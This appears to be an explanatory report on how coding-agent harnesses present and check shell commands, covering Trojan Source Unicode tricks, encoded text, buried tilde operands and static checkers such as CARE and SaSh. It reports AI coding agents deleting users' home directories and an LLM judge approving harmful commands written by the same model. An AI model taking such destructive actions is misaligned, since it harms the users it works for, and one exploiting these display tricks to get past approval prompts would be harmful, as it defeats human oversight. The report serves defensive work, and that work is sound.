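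Other characters change the order in which text is displayed. Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, so a line that combines them with English has to run both ways. The computer stores the characters in logical order, and Unicode's bidirectional algorithm arranges them for display. Invisible direction controls can override the usual arrangement, so a person may see all the correct characters in a misleading order.

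A checker can search for these controls by code point. Debian's *unicode-trojan*, an automatic check for software packages, contains a list of the code points. The same characters also appear in legitimate text, where they keep mixed Arabic and English readable.

The search can miss a misleading display because ordinary letters can also cause reordering, even by accident. Two Hebrew file names in a row may appear in reverse order, so the source and destination of a copy command can look swapped.

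Technical Standard 55 addresses this problem by changing how a line is displayed. The software divides the line into the parts whose order matters to the program and arranges them in a fixed direction. It applies the bidirectional algorithm only inside each part, so a Hebrew name stays readable and in its place. The method covers Bash, a widely used shell. A harness that already parses commands to match them against rules has much of the information it needs to display them this way.

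The Unicode Consortium also recommends that editors offer a way to show invisible characters as small marks without changing how those characters affect the surrounding text. Another hazard is that programs differ in which characters they treat as line endings. An editor may show two lines where the program that runs the text reads only one, so a safe display has to break lines where that program does.

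### How editors and code hosts came to add warnings

Many of today's warnings date from Boucher and Anderson's paper. They showed that characters controlling text direction, placed inside comments and quoted text, could make source code appear in a different order from the one the computer follows. A reviewer could then approve code that did something other than what it seemed to do. Boucher and Anderson demonstrated this in 12 languages, including Bash.

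The pair began telling software makers in July 2021 and published the work on 1 November, after a 99-day embargo (Light Blue Touchpaper, *Trojan Source*, 2021). Nine of the 19 organisations they contacted committed to a fix. GitHub announced its banner a day before publication (GitHub, *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text*, 2021). According to later versions of the paper, GitHub and Bitbucket began showing direction controls as visible code points. The code host GitLab and the editor Visual Studio Code marked possible lookalike letters as well. The Rust compiler began to reject unescaped direction controls, but the Java team thought editors should handle the problem.

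In January 2022, *Avoiding Source Code Spoofing* (Davis, Leroy and colleagues, 2022) proposed a Unicode Consortium working group on the problem. The Unicode Consortium (2023) describes Technical Standard 55 as that group's final output.

Boucher and Anderson also looked for earlier uses of the technique. GitHub searched more than a billion commits, which are saved sets of changes, for direction controls left open in comments or quoted text. The search found 7,444 commits, of which 98.8% were false positives. These typically came from stray controls at the start of file paths or badly formed strings in right-to-left languages, and the researchers suspected that faulty developer tools caused most of them. The remaining 1.2% included deliberately obscured code and a test file for a security scanner, so not all of it was malicious.

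Almost all of this check's alarms were false, but it flagged fewer than one commit in 130,000, so its false-block rate, as defined here, is tiny. A developer might work for years without seeing a false alarm. The catch rate can't be calculated from this search because nobody knows how many disguised changes it missed.

GitHub (2025) has since added a warning for files that contain other invisible characters, noting that AI in particular may interpret the hidden text differently from how it appears. curl's maintainer pointed out that the warning did not cover the lookalike letter in his project, and GitHub told him it was working on a fix. Gitea, another code host, already highlighted a similar swap. Atlassian, which makes Bitbucket, highlights direction controls in its products and explains that they could obscure malicious code.

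### What agent harnesses display

A permission prompt can mislead people in the same way as a code review. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) lists characters that reorder displayed text among the threats to coding harnesses, because a person asked to grant administrator rights may approve a different command from the one on the screen.

Several harnesses have changed their approval prompts in response to such problems. Claude Code had a flaw that let tabs or invisible characters hide parts of a command in its approval dialog. Anthropic fixed it in August 2026, according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.223 Major Updates* (2026). OpenClaw's *Security* notes say that the open-source agent's prompts now show invisible formatting characters as visible codes, so a zero-width space no longer disappears.

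Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, checks web addresses for deceptive characters and warns about them when it asks for confirmation. The warning shows the address in Punycode, the ASCII form that the internet's naming system uses. In Punycode, `dаta.example`, whose first `a` is Cyrillic, becomes `xn--dta-6cd.example`, which is easy to tell apart from `data.example`. A legitimate Russian address also becomes a string starting with `xn--`, so a harness that showed only Punycode would make such addresses unreadable to the people who use them.

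Gemini CLI also strips deceptive characters from terminal output, which is reasonable for text that people will only read. A permission prompt should not strip characters from the display while leaving them in the command, because the user would then approve a different command from the one the shell receives. The harness should show the characters or refuse the command. If it removes them, it should remove them from both the display and the command, then ask the user to approve the result.

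Release notes show that a problem existed and that developers changed the software, but not whether users notice the new display. Many of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command, so a strange code in the middle of a line may not stop many people. A checker that blocks the command, or at least holds it until the user answers a separate question, doesn't depend on anyone noticing the code.

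A model-based reviewer is a poor substitute for a simple character search. *Trojan Source* followed earlier work in which the same researchers used lookalikes and direction controls to break machine-learning systems for translation and for filtering abusive text, according to Light Blue Touchpaper. Current models may handle these characters better than those older systems did. But a search by code point takes little compute and gives the same answer every time, so a harness can run it first and pass the result to the model.

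### Encoded text

Encoding can make text unreadable without any unusual characters. Base64, a common method, rewrites data as letters, digits and a few signs so that images and other files can pass through systems that accept only text. For example, "data" becomes `ZGF0YQ==`. A program can decode this immediately because Base64 uses no secret key, but a person at a prompt can't read it.

A checker can look for long runs of Base64 characters and try to decode them. Short strings are harder to classify. For example, the word `data` is valid Base64 because it consists of four permitted letters, but it decodes to three meaningless bytes. The checker needs other signs of encoding, such as the length of the string or a decoding program elsewhere in the command.

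A lot of harmless material also looks like hidden text. Base64 is often used for security certificates, small images in web pages, the checksums that `npm` records for downloaded packages, and passwords in configuration files for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many servers. An agent may also encode a long piece of text so that the shell doesn't interpret its quotation marks.

Decoding may not reveal the content if someone has encoded the text several times or encrypted it with a key the checker lacks, but the disguise itself is still evidence of risk. In 2017, Daniel Bohannon and Lee Holmes used this idea to build Revoke-Obfuscation, a tool that detected disguised scripts in PowerShell, Microsoft's command language. It measured features of a script's text and syntax tree, such as how often particular characters appeared, and compared them with those of a large collection of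 scripts. It could do this without recovering the original script, because a disguise that hides a script's purpose usually makes the script look unlike ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues use the same principle in their command checker, which decodes what it can within fixed limits and also treats nesting typical of disguise as a risk.

Encoded text is stronger evidence of danger when harmless commands rarely contain it. Suppose again that 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, and that 20% of dangerous commands contain encoded text, compared with 0.1% of harmless ones. All three figures are invented. Out of a million commands, 200 dangerous and 999 harmless ones would contain encoded text, so about 17% of the encoded commands would be dangerous. Finding encoded text would therefore raise the estimated chance of danger from 0.1% to about 17%, even without decoding it. If 2% of harmless commands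 contained encoded text, that chance would be only about 1%.

At either level, most flagged commands are harmless, so a permanent block would be excessive. The harness could send the command back to the agent to be rewritten in plain text, which would add little work to a legitimate task. Images and encrypted files have no plain-text version, but the checker can still find out where the data came from and which program will receive it.

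## Long pipelines, buried arguments and aliases

A command can mislead a reader even when every character in it is ordinary and visible. The danger may be in the sixth of nine steps on a line, at the end of a list of harmless folders, or behind a name defined elsewhere. A parser handles the first two easily, but it needs the definition to handle the third.

### Several commands on one line

Agents tend to write longer commands than people would type. LM Studio's *How Auto Review works in Bionic* (2026), which describes the command checker in the company's agent, Bionic, attributes this to current models combining steps to save tokens and requests. The user then has to work out which steps will run and approve or reject them all at once.

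This is easy to get wrong, even with a harmless line:

`true || echo A && echo B`

The shell line `true || echo A && echo B` prints B. The program `true` does nothing and always succeeds, `||` runs the next command only if the previous one failed, and `&&` runs it only if the previous one succeeded. In C and many other languages, `&&` binds more tightly than `||`, so a programmer used to those languages might expect the line to print nothing. The shell gives the two operators equal precedence and works from left to right, so it skips `echo A` and runs `echo B`. If the last command were a deletion, someone applying the C rule would approve it, believing it would never run, whereas a shell parser always groups the commands correctly.

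Checkers that treat a command as one string of text can also miss risks in chained commands. A filter that approves a line because it begins with a permitted program also approves whatever follows the chaining operator. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of agents misusing files, and they cite chaining as one reason that command filters failed. In 31 of those reports, prompts also gave users too little information.

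Searching the whole line for a forbidden name has a different fault, because it also matches text that only mentions the name. The policy wording in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) covers a deletion that is part of a chain or follows `sudo`, a wrapper that runs another command with administrator rights. It exempts both previews that delete nothing and notes that only contain the words of a deletion command. A parser can tell a program from a quoted phrase by its position in the tree, but recognising a preview also requires information about each program's options.

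### A home directory at the end of a list

In December 2025, a Reddit user reported that Claude Code had wiped their Mac after they asked it to clean up an old repository. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* dates the post to 8 December. The next day the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the explanation that Claude had given after reading the user's log, including the command:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

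`rm -rf` deletes everything passed to it without asking for confirmation. In most shells, an unquoted tilde at the start of a word stands for the user's home directory, which normally holds their documents, settings and credentials. The shell replaces such symbols with what they stand for, a step called expansion, before `rm` starts.

*The blast radius principle* (2026), an essay on destructive commands, uses the same line as the third step of a proposed cleanup in a worked example. The earlier steps delete a packages folder and two configuration files, so a reader passes several plausible deletions before reaching the tilde.

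A checker can take the command apart as the shell would. It splits the line at the spaces and finds one program, one group of options and four operands, which are the arguments that name what the program should act on. Suppose that the user is called sam and that the agent is working in `/Users/sam/shop`:

| Operand | Full path | Inside the project? |
|---|---|---|
| `tests/` | `/Users/sam/shop/tests/` | Yes |
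| `patches/` | `/Users/sam/shop/patches/` | Yes |
| `plan/` | `/Users/sam/shop/plan/` | Yes |
| `~/` | `/Users/sam/` | No, and the project is inside it |

A checker needs only one rule, which blocks any recursive deletion of the home directory or a folder above it. The first three paths pass and the fourth fails. The checker makes the same comparisons wherever the tilde appears in the list, and whether the command is the first of the session or the fiftieth.

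The command is 31 characters long, and the two dangerous characters come after three folders that fit the request. Someone who has just confirmed three project folders will probably expect a fourth. The developer Waylon Walker wrote that the first half of the command looked good to him. He still thought the danger in the whole line was fairly obvious, but worried about missing something similar in a longer script.

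The last space also matters, because without it the line would end in `plan/~/`. The shell does not expand a tilde in the middle of a word, so that path would refer to a folder named `~` inside `plan`.

Unlike a ban on every `rm -rf`, this rule would have allowed a command that deleted only the first three folders. Simply searching for `~/` would work less well, because it would flag harmless paths such as `~/shop/tests` and could miss the home directory when it is written another way.

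The incident shows how much damage two characters can do, but it is weaker evidence about human reviewers than its fame suggests, because nobody may have seen the command before it ran. Docker, which sells a sandbox for agents, discusses the setting that turns off Claude Code's prompts but does not say whether this user had enabled it.

A prompt could show the expanded paths to the user as well. *The blast radius principle* recommends listing the exact targets and effects and asking for a typed confirmation tied to that list. A line ending in `/Users/sam/` looks less like a project folder than one ending in `~/`, although a tired reader may still stop reading before the end.

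### When the tilde means something else

People who understand the tilde can still misjudge it. *SC2088*, a documentation page for the shell script checker ShellCheck, warns that a tilde does not expand inside quotation marks. The path `"~/notes"` therefore refers to a folder named `~` in the current location, and a program given that path may create one.

Trying to delete a file or folder named `~` can delete the user's home directory instead, because the shell reads an unescaped tilde as the path to that directory. This happened in one of the reports collected by Zhong and colleagues, where an agent tried to delete a file named `~`. Docker describes a similar report from November 2025 about a stray folder that Claude Code had created itself. A user who knew about the folder could easily approve the deletion, because the command appears to name exactly what they want to remove. Writing `./~`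 avoids this because it refers to the item in the current folder.

Shells also differ in when they expand a tilde. According to *The blast radius principle*, Bash leaves it alone in an argument such as `--output-dir=~/projects/site/content`, while zsh, the usual shell on a Mac, expands it if the user has turned on a particular option. A checker that assumes the wrong shell or setting will resolve the wrong path.

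The rules that people write for checkers have the same problem. A user's *Feature Request(antigravity-cli & antigravity 2)* asks Google to expand the tilde in permission rules for its Antigravity coding agent. Without expansion, a rule that permits writing to a folder under `~/` looks valid but matches nothing. This is a nuisance in an allow rule, but a deny rule with the same defect would leave a folder unprotected while the user believed it was protected.

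### Names with definitions elsewhere

An alias is a short name that the shell replaces with a longer command. For example, many developers define `ll` as `ls -l`, which lists files with their details. A shell function runs a series of commands under one name. The definition of an alias or function doesn't appear in the command that uses it.

Knowing their own aliases can even mislead developers. Some define `rm` as `rm -i`, which asks before each deletion. Bash applies the alias when they type at a terminal but normally ignores aliases in non-interactive shells, which a harness may use to run commands. A developer who approves `rm notes.txt` expecting a second confirmation prompt may never get one.

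The same command name can also mean different things in different shells. LM Studio notes that `cat` is a separate program in Bash but an alias in PowerShell for a command that behaves differently, so its checker has separate rules for the two shells.

Variables have caused some of the worst reported losses. Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on cases where GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, the model had tried to redefine `$HOME`, the variable that holds the home directory's path, to point to a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. According to Sottiaux, this mostly happened when users gave Codex full access and ran it without a sandbox or automatic review.

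A month later the developer Sebastien Guillemot lost 700 GB in a similar way, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. He had asked Claude for a script to clean up temporary files left by agents, and Claude then tested whether the script would refuse to delete important folders. According to *Claude安全机制大翻车，AI怒删开发者700GB主目录* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, the test stored the home directory's path in a variable and correctly classed it as a folder to protect. The clean-up step after the test reused that variable and deleted the folder it pointed to.

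Each of those steps makes sense by itself, but a reader has to remember the variable's value from the first step when they reach the second, perhaps many lines later. A checker that receives both steps can track the value automatically.

A symbolic link is a filesystem entry that points to another file or folder. yurukusa, who publishes a safety add-on for Claude Code, summarises a report from a Windows user whose project contained a folder that was actually a link to their home directory. Claude followed the link and deleted everything there. Neither a person nor a parser could have told from the path alone where it led, but a checker can look this up in the filesystem.

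Even that check is easy to get wrong. *The blast radius principle* includes a small program for it and describes mistakes in earlier versions. One version simplified a path's text before following its links, which can lead to a different file from the one a command would reach. Comparing only the start of two paths is also a mistake, since `/project-backup` begins with `/project` but is a separate folder. Another program can also replace a folder with a link between the check and the command.

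### Experiments on misread code

Researchers have tested how people misread small pieces of valid code, mostly in C and similar languages. They call these pieces atoms of confusion. *Fixation-related potentials reveal that confusing program code elicits a late frontal positivity* (2024) defines an atom as a pattern that a computer can execute without ambiguity but that programmers misinterpret or find hard to understand.

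Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, took candidate patterns from code known to be confusing. They tested 73 people on code with these patterns and equivalent code without them. People misunderstood the code with the patterns significantly more often. In a second experiment, with 43 people, they measured the effect of removing the patterns from larger programs. Van de Wetering, Solovyeva and Castor (2026), in *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?*, report that some patterns raised error rates by up to 60%.

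One of the patterns involves missing braces. In the C line `if(V) F(); G();`, only `F` depends on the condition, and `G` always runs. The shell has a close equivalent:

`test -d build && echo found; echo done`

The first part checks whether a folder called `build` exists. If it doesn't, the shell skips `echo found` but still runs `echo done`, because the semicolon ends the conditional part. A hurried reader could easily assume both messages depend on the check.

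The effect also occurs in Java, and the patterns are fairly common. In *Atoms of Confusion in Java* (2021), participants wrote down what short programs would print, and seven of the 14 patterns tested made them 2.7 to 56 times more likely to make a mistake. *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018) found one of 15 known patterns in every 23 lines, on average, across 14 large C and C++ projects.

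People probably make similar mistakes with shell commands, but nobody seems to have measured them. Horowitz and Heer (2026), in *ShellVis*, looked for formal studies of the difficulties of shell scripts and found none. Many of the C patterns have no counterpart in the shell, and the shell has hazards of its own. Horowitz and Heer demonstrate one with a tool that runs a script in a sandbox and shows the effect of each line. Their example script is meant to move photos into folders named after years. The command `mv photo.jpg 2019` does this if a folder called `2019` exists. If not, it renames the photo to `2019`, and the next photo from that year replaces it. The command's text is the same in both cases, so a parser can't tell which will happen without checking the disk.

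The experiments also have limited relevance to the home-directory example. The participants were trying to work out what the code did, and some got it wrong. Most developers know what `~/` means and could explain the danger if someone pointed to it, so failing to notice it is more like missing a rare target in a visual search. The two kinds of error probably need different remedies. Highlighting the last operand might help a reviewer notice the tilde, but it would do little for someone who applies the wrong rule to `||` and `&&`.

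*Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code* (Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues, 2020) questions whether correct answers are enough to study comprehension. Someone can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, or understand a pattern and still answer wrongly because of a mistake elsewhere.

A model-based reviewer may make some of the same errors, since it reads code without necessarily parsing it. van de Wetering and colleagues asked three models to predict the output of C++ programs with and without confusing patterns. Operator precedence did not measurably affect the predictions, but when the programs contained numbers in an unusual notation, ChatGPT's score fell from five correct answers out of five to two. Five programs per pattern are too few for a reliable error rate, but the results give some reason to have a parser work out a command's structure before a model judges it.

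### Alarming commands that are safe

A long command can also look much more dangerous than it is. One of LM Studio's examples from its own agents is a chain of about ten commands with many nested parts and conditions, including a step that exits with an error. The chain compares a branch with the main version of a project, searches the differences for mentions of one feature and prints the result. A person would have to check every part to be sure that it does nothing else.

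The first stage of LM Studio's checker, the Shell Judge, does this without a language model. It parses the command into a tree, then lists every program that might start, every value its arguments might take and every file the shell itself might read or write. It approves the command only if a rule covers each item on the list.

Consider LM Studio's two-line example:

`base=$(git merge-base HEAD main)`

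`git diff $base > changes.patch`

The first line finds where the current branch split from the main one and stores that commit's identifier in `base`. The second writes all changes since that point to a file. Before approving this, the Shell Judge must determine what `$base` can contain, because `git diff` has an option that writes to any file the caller names. It has a rule that `git merge-base` returns a commit identifier, which is harmless in that position. But `git merge-base` might also fail and leave `base` empty, so the checker also checks that the second line would be safe with an empty value, a case few people at a prompt would think of.

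The same tracking exposes differences between commands that look alike. LM Studio shows a line that stores a file name in a variable and then writes "done" to that file. The Shell Judge accepts the line when the name is `notes.txt` and refuses it when the name is `/etc/passwd`, a system file that lists user accounts. The Shell Judge follows up to 1,000 possible values and treats a variable as unknown if a loop keeps changing it.

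The developer who wrote LM Studio's account reports that the Shell Judge can approve up to 82% of the commands his agent runs, and calls the figure anecdotal. The rest go to a model-based reviewer, and some of those then go to the user. That could save a lot of tedious reading. But the figure doesn't measure how many dangerous commands the checker catches or how many safe ones it wrongly blocks. Many of the commands it sends to the reviewer are presumably safe, since it sends everything it can't prove safe. LM Studio has 11,651 internal tests for the checker but gives no results for a separate set of dangerous commands.

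### What the checker has to know

The Shell Judge's proofs hold only under certain assumptions about the computer, because the same command can be safe on one computer and unsafe on another. LM Studio assumes that `git` is really Git and that nobody has configured it to run something malicious. The checker refuses any command that sets an environment variable, a named value that programs read when they start, because such values can change what a familiar program does. Even an ordinary assignment may be unsafe if an environment variable with that name already exists.

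What an alias or function does also depends on the shell that runs it. A checker with access to that shell can look up the definition. In Bash, `type ll` shows what `ll` stands for. A checker on a remote server that receives only the text `ll` has to guess or treat the name as unknown. The lookup must use the same shell settings as the command will, or it may report an alias that the shell will ignore.

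A more basic weakness of a list of forbidden names is that it can't cover every program that can delete or overwrite a file, since many exist and anyone can write another. In 52 of the 290 reports, Zhong and colleagues found filters that judged a command's text without regard to its effects. The Shell Judge uses a list of approved commands instead, because a missing entry then only causes an extra review, whereas a missing entry on a forbidden list lets a dangerous command through.

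Approving programs by name alone is still too permissive. Zhong and colleagues cite attacks that used the arguments of approved commands to write files or run other code. LM Studio's rules therefore specify which arguments a program may receive. The Shell Judge accepts `node --version`, which prints a version number, but not `node` in general, which can run any JavaScript program.

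## What static analysis can and cannot establish

LM Studio's Shell Judge and CARE, the static checker that Liu and colleagues built, both assess a command without running it. Shell Judge approves a command only if its rules cover everything the command might do. CARE adds up signs of danger, so it can give a verdict on commands that its rules only partly cover. The reliability of these verdicts depends on the information the checker has about each program and on whether it parses the command the same way the shell will.

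### How CARE scores a command

CARE first rewrites a command into a standard form. For example, `bash -c "ls src"` starts a second shell only to run `ls src`, so CARE removes the wrapper and examines `ls src`. It then parses the command into a tree. If parsing fails and the text contains signs of high risk, CARE blocks the command.

From the tree, CARE computes four scores between 0 and 1:

- The program score comes from a list of about 250 programs, grouped by what they do, such as reading files, downloading or destroying data. Certain options and targets raise the score.
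- The path score is 0 for files inside the project and high for files that hold secrets, even if the command only reads them.
- The pattern score comes from 139 rules for known dangerous patterns. Of these, 123 correspond to entries in public catalogues of attack techniques, and they carry more weight than the 16 that Liu and colleagues wrote themselves.
- The structure score reflects how the parts of the command fit together. A pipe between two ordinary programs scores close to 0, while a pipe that feeds text to a shell for execution scores 1.

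The path, pattern and structure scores each record only the worst item found, so harmless items can't dilute a dangerous one. CARE then combines the four scores:

score = *w*₁ × program + *w*₂ × path + *w*₃ × pattern + *w*₄ × structure

The weights add up to 1. The weights, scores and thresholds in the example below are invented. In it, the checker allows a command that scores less than 0.2 and blocks one that scores 0.6 or more.

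| | Invented weight | `cp notes.txt drafts/` | `rsync -a build/ server:/site/` | `rm -rf /` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Path | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Pattern | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Structure | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| Result | | Allow | Uncertain | Block |

The first command copies a file within the project, and the last deletes everything on the disk. The middle one copies a build folder to another machine, which could be a routine release or a leak. The command's text doesn't show which.

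CARE settles most uncertain cases without a language model. It blocks a command if, for example, a well-attested rule matches or the command reads a secret or writes to a protected path. The model classifies the rest, using the command, the score and the matching rules, and is instructed to answer "dangerous" when in doubt. In Liu and colleagues' main test, 117 of 549 commands were uncertain. Fixed rules blocked 94 of them, and the model blocked 20 of the other 23. The three it allowed were harmless copies between machines.

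### What CARE caught and missed

The main test contained 220 dangerous commands, mostly from public collections of attack tests, and 329 harmless ones, mostly from a collection of everyday Bash commands. CARE blocked 167 of the dangerous commands, a catch rate of 75.91%, and three of the harmless ones, a false-block rate of 0.91% (the paper calls this the false-positive rate). The 75-point gap between the two rates means that these dangers, as a group, are clearly machine-legible.

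Liu and colleagues' headline figure is F1, which combines both kinds of error in one number:

F1 = 2 × caught ÷ (2 × caught + missed + wrongly blocked)

CARE caught 167 dangerous commands, missed 53 and wrongly blocked three harmless ones. Its F1 was therefore 334 ÷ 390, or 85.64%, where a perfect checker scores 100%. It took 2.32 milliseconds per command on average. Without the language model, CARE blocks every uncertain command. That version caught the same 167 dangerous commands but wrongly blocked six harmless ones, for an F1 of 84.99%, and took 0.34 milliseconds.

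F1 depends on how common dangerous commands are, and in this test they made up 40% of the total. If only 1 in 1,000 were dangerous and both error rates stayed the same, then out of a million commands CARE would catch 759 of the 1,000 dangerous ones and wrongly block about 9,100 harmless ones. Its F1 would be about 14%. The false-block rate is uncertain because CARE wrongly blocked only three commands in the test. The true rate for commands like these could plausibly be from 0.3% to 2.6%.

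Liu and colleagues also had the same language model judge every command by itself. It caught 67% of the dangerous commands, blocked 11% of the harmless ones and took 46 milliseconds per command. This was a fairly small open model, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the strongest current models would do.

The 53 misses were unevenly spread:

| Kind of danger | Commands in the test | Missed |
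|---|---|---|
| Reaching outside the project | 80 | 30 |
| Loosening permissions | 34 | 10 |
| Lasting changes to the machine | 24 | 6 |
| Destroying data | 26 | 3 |
| Exposing credentials | 38 | 3 |
| Downloading and running code | 5 | 1 |
| Using up the machine's resources | 13 | 0 |

The categories are approximate, and some contain few commands. Still, CARE did well on credentials, probably because programs keep them in well-known places that a checker can list. Nobody can write a general list of the other folders an agent has good reason to visit.

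When Liu and colleagues lowered the bottom threshold by a third, the version without the model caught 213 of the 220 dangerous commands, including most of those it had missed before. But it also blocked 76 harmless commands instead of six. The gap between the catch rate and the false-block rate stayed at about 74 points, so the stricter setting was no better at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones.

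CARE did worse on commands from other sources. One set came from GTFOBins, a catalogue of ordinary programs that attackers can misuse, and another from an archive of published exploits. The reported scores imply that CARE caught 59% of the first set and 54% of the second. It blocked 13% and 8% of the harmless commands paired with them, far more than the 0.91% in the main test. Part of that increase was deliberate, because nearly a third of the pool of harmless commands contained alarming words such as `rm`. A user whose agent often deletes temporary files might see harmless commands blocked at closer to these higher rates.

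In the last test, Liu and colleagues asked a coding model for harmful commands, collected 600, and ran them in a sandbox. They counted a command as realised harm if the checker allowed it and it ran successfully. With no checker, 74.83% of the commands met this definition. CARE reduced that to 37.33% without its language model, but only to 52.50% with it. CARE's language model had released 92 commands that the static stages would have blocked, and 91 of them ran successfully.

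In the main test, the model had corrected three mistakes and introduced none. Liu and colleagues suggest it did badly here because the same model had written the commands it was judging. They recommend leaving the model out where preventing harm matters more than avoiding interruptions. The measure is rough because a command can run successfully without doing the damage its author intended.

### Patterns and effects

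CARE's pattern rules look for forms that have been dangerous before. ShellCheck, the most widely used checker for shell scripts, relies on patterns too, although it looks for mistakes rather than attacks. Lazarek, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again*, show the limits of this approach with a bug in the Linux updater for Steam, a video game store. The updater contained this line:

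`rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*`

The variable should hold the folder where Steam is installed. If the script fails to find that folder, the variable is empty, and the line deletes everything on the disk that the user has permission to delete. This happened to several people.

Lazarek and colleagues wrote two repairs that differ by one character. Both contain the suspicious deletion, but the first runs it only if the folder is not the root of the disk, and the second only if it is. ShellCheck could not detect that the first repair was safe or that the second was certain to be disastrous.

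A checker can instead work out what a script would do to the files. Shseer, a research tool from Brown University, parses the script, builds a model of the system's state, and simulates the script on that model, according to Narsipur. *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, by Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, describes SaSh, a system from the same group that works similarly.

The simulation uses symbolic execution, which replaces an unknown value with a symbol and keeps track of what must be true of it. In the Steam script, SaSh handles the bug as follows:

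1. The script tries to enter the folder that contains the updater. SaSh doesn't know whether this will succeed, so it follows both possibilities.
2. If it succeeds, `STEAMROOT` holds the folder's path. If it fails, `STEAMROOT` is empty.
3. At the deletion, SaSh looks up what `rm -rf` does and marks the target as deleted. In the branch where the variable is empty, the target is everything under the root.
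4. A solver, a program that tests whether a set of conditions can all hold at once, confirms that this branch is possible, and SaSh issues a warning.

If the script first checks whether the variable is empty, no branch reaches the deletion with an empty value, so SaSh does not give that warning. SaSh found the bug in the full 450-line updater in 4.8 seconds.

The model of the file system also lets SaSh detect conflicts between harmless-looking commands. After `rm a.txt`, the command `cat a.txt` must fail because the file is gone. Moving two files to the same name destroys the first. One real script, like the photo script in Horowitz and Heer's example, moved many files to a destination that might not be a folder. SaSh warned that the script would lose data unless the folder already existed. A static checker can therefore report a condition even if it can't check the disk to see whether it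 holds.

Lazarek and colleagues tested SaSh and ShellCheck on 61 scripts with 116 known bugs. SaSh found 115. ShellCheck gave a relevant warning for 42, even with vague warnings counted in its favour. Once the bugs were fixed, SaSh's warnings stopped, but ShellCheck still gave warnings for seven of the 42. When the researchers rewrote the scripts containing those 42 bugs without changing their behaviour, SaSh found all 42 again and ShellCheck found none.

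The comparison somewhat favours SaSh, because its developers studied these scripts before choosing which kinds of bug to look for. But SaSh also found 70 new bugs in 44 open-source projects, and by the time of writing the maintainers had accepted 27 fixes. In the comparison, SaSh missed only one script, which deleted a folder the user had named. Users often want a folder they name to be deleted, so only someone who knew the script's purpose could call this a bug.

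### Where the facts about commands come from

SaSh can simulate a command such as `rm` only because its developers wrote a specification by hand that describes what the command does. According to the specification for `rm -r -f` with one path, if a file or folder exists at that path, the command deletes it and reports success. If a command has no specification, SaSh treats it as having no effects, which avoids false alarms but could hide a real danger.

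*Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues, 2025) automates this work. It gives a command's manual to a language model, which lists the options and the kinds of argument the command accepts. It then generates many combinations of options, arguments and starting files, runs each combination in a sandbox, records what happens to the files, and summarises the results as a specification. For `rm` alone, it generated about 8.7 million combinations.

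The language model only reads the manual, so the claims about a command's effects come from watching the program run. Caruca produced correct specifications for 59 of the 60 commands that Lamprou and colleagues could check against existing specifications, and they report that it now supplies all the specifications Shseer uses. However, Caruca tests only some of the ways a command can run. It normally tries at most four options at a time, which covers 99.998% of the uses the researchers found in scripts on GitHub, and it doesn't vary environment variables, although these can change what a program does.

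Relying on documentation alone is riskier. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) tested a checker for invalid commands, such as those with an option that doesn't exist, on 9,930 commands. Checking only the syntax and whether the program was installed caught half of the invalid commands, with no false alarms. Also comparing each option with the program's help text caught 95.8%, but wrongly flagged 10% of the valid commands. All 198 false alarms involved real options that the checker had failed to extract from the help text.

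A harness can safely reject a command whose program is missing, because a checker can establish that fact. An unfamiliar option is weaker evidence of a problem, and *Look Before You Leap* turns it into a warning.

### Over-approximation

A checker often can't work out exactly what a command will do, but it may be able to calculate a set that includes every effect the command could have, and perhaps some it couldn't. This is called over-approximation. If every effect in the set is acceptable, the command is safe. If any effect is unacceptable, the command may be dangerous, or that effect may be one it couldn't have.

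Suppose a script sets `name` to either `a.txt` or `b.txt` and then runs this command:

`rm "build/$name"`

The policy allows deletions only inside `build`, and both possible targets are allowed. But a checker that doesn't track `name` can establish only that the path begins with `build/`. The path `build/../notes.txt` also begins that way, yet it is outside the folder because `..` means the folder above. The checker therefore has to refuse the command, even though it is safe.

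A more precise checker would record both names, as the Shell Judge records possible values, and approve the deletion. But this precision takes more work, and outside input can produce more values than any checker can list.

Abstract interpretation is a general method for making such estimates. It runs a program on summaries instead of actual values, such as "a path inside `build`" or "a number from 1 to 10". Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, proposes using it to compare everything a script might do with the permissions the script declares. *Combining static analysis and dynamic symbolic execution in a toolchain* (2023) notes that abstract interpretation works well on programs of realistic size but loses some precision. Dynamic symbolic execution, which is related to SaSh's method, can find the actual inputs that trigger a problem, but it may have too many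 paths to explore or never finish.

### Why no checker can be perfect

No checker can handle every program, always give the right answer and always finish. Suppose one could tell whether any script would delete `notes.txt`. A programmer could then write a script that runs the checker on the script itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The script exits without deleting the file if the checker predicts a deletion, and deletes it otherwise. Either way the prediction is wrong, so no such checker can exist.

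Alan Turing used a similar argument in 1936 to prove that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish. Henry Rice later extended the result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute. Even parsing a shell script can run into this limit. Jeannerod and Treinen point out in *Mining Debian Maintainer Scripts* that parsing is undecidable if a script may define aliases without restriction.

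Every checker therefore involves a trade-off. The Shell Judge refuses some safe commands. SaSh misses some bugs. It normally follows a loop only three times and assumes that most commands succeed, because otherwise it would warn about almost every script. Even so, it could not finish analyzing three of 119 correct scripts within an hour because they were too complicated. CARE always gives an answer, but it does not guarantee that the commands it allows are safe or that those it blocks are dangerous.

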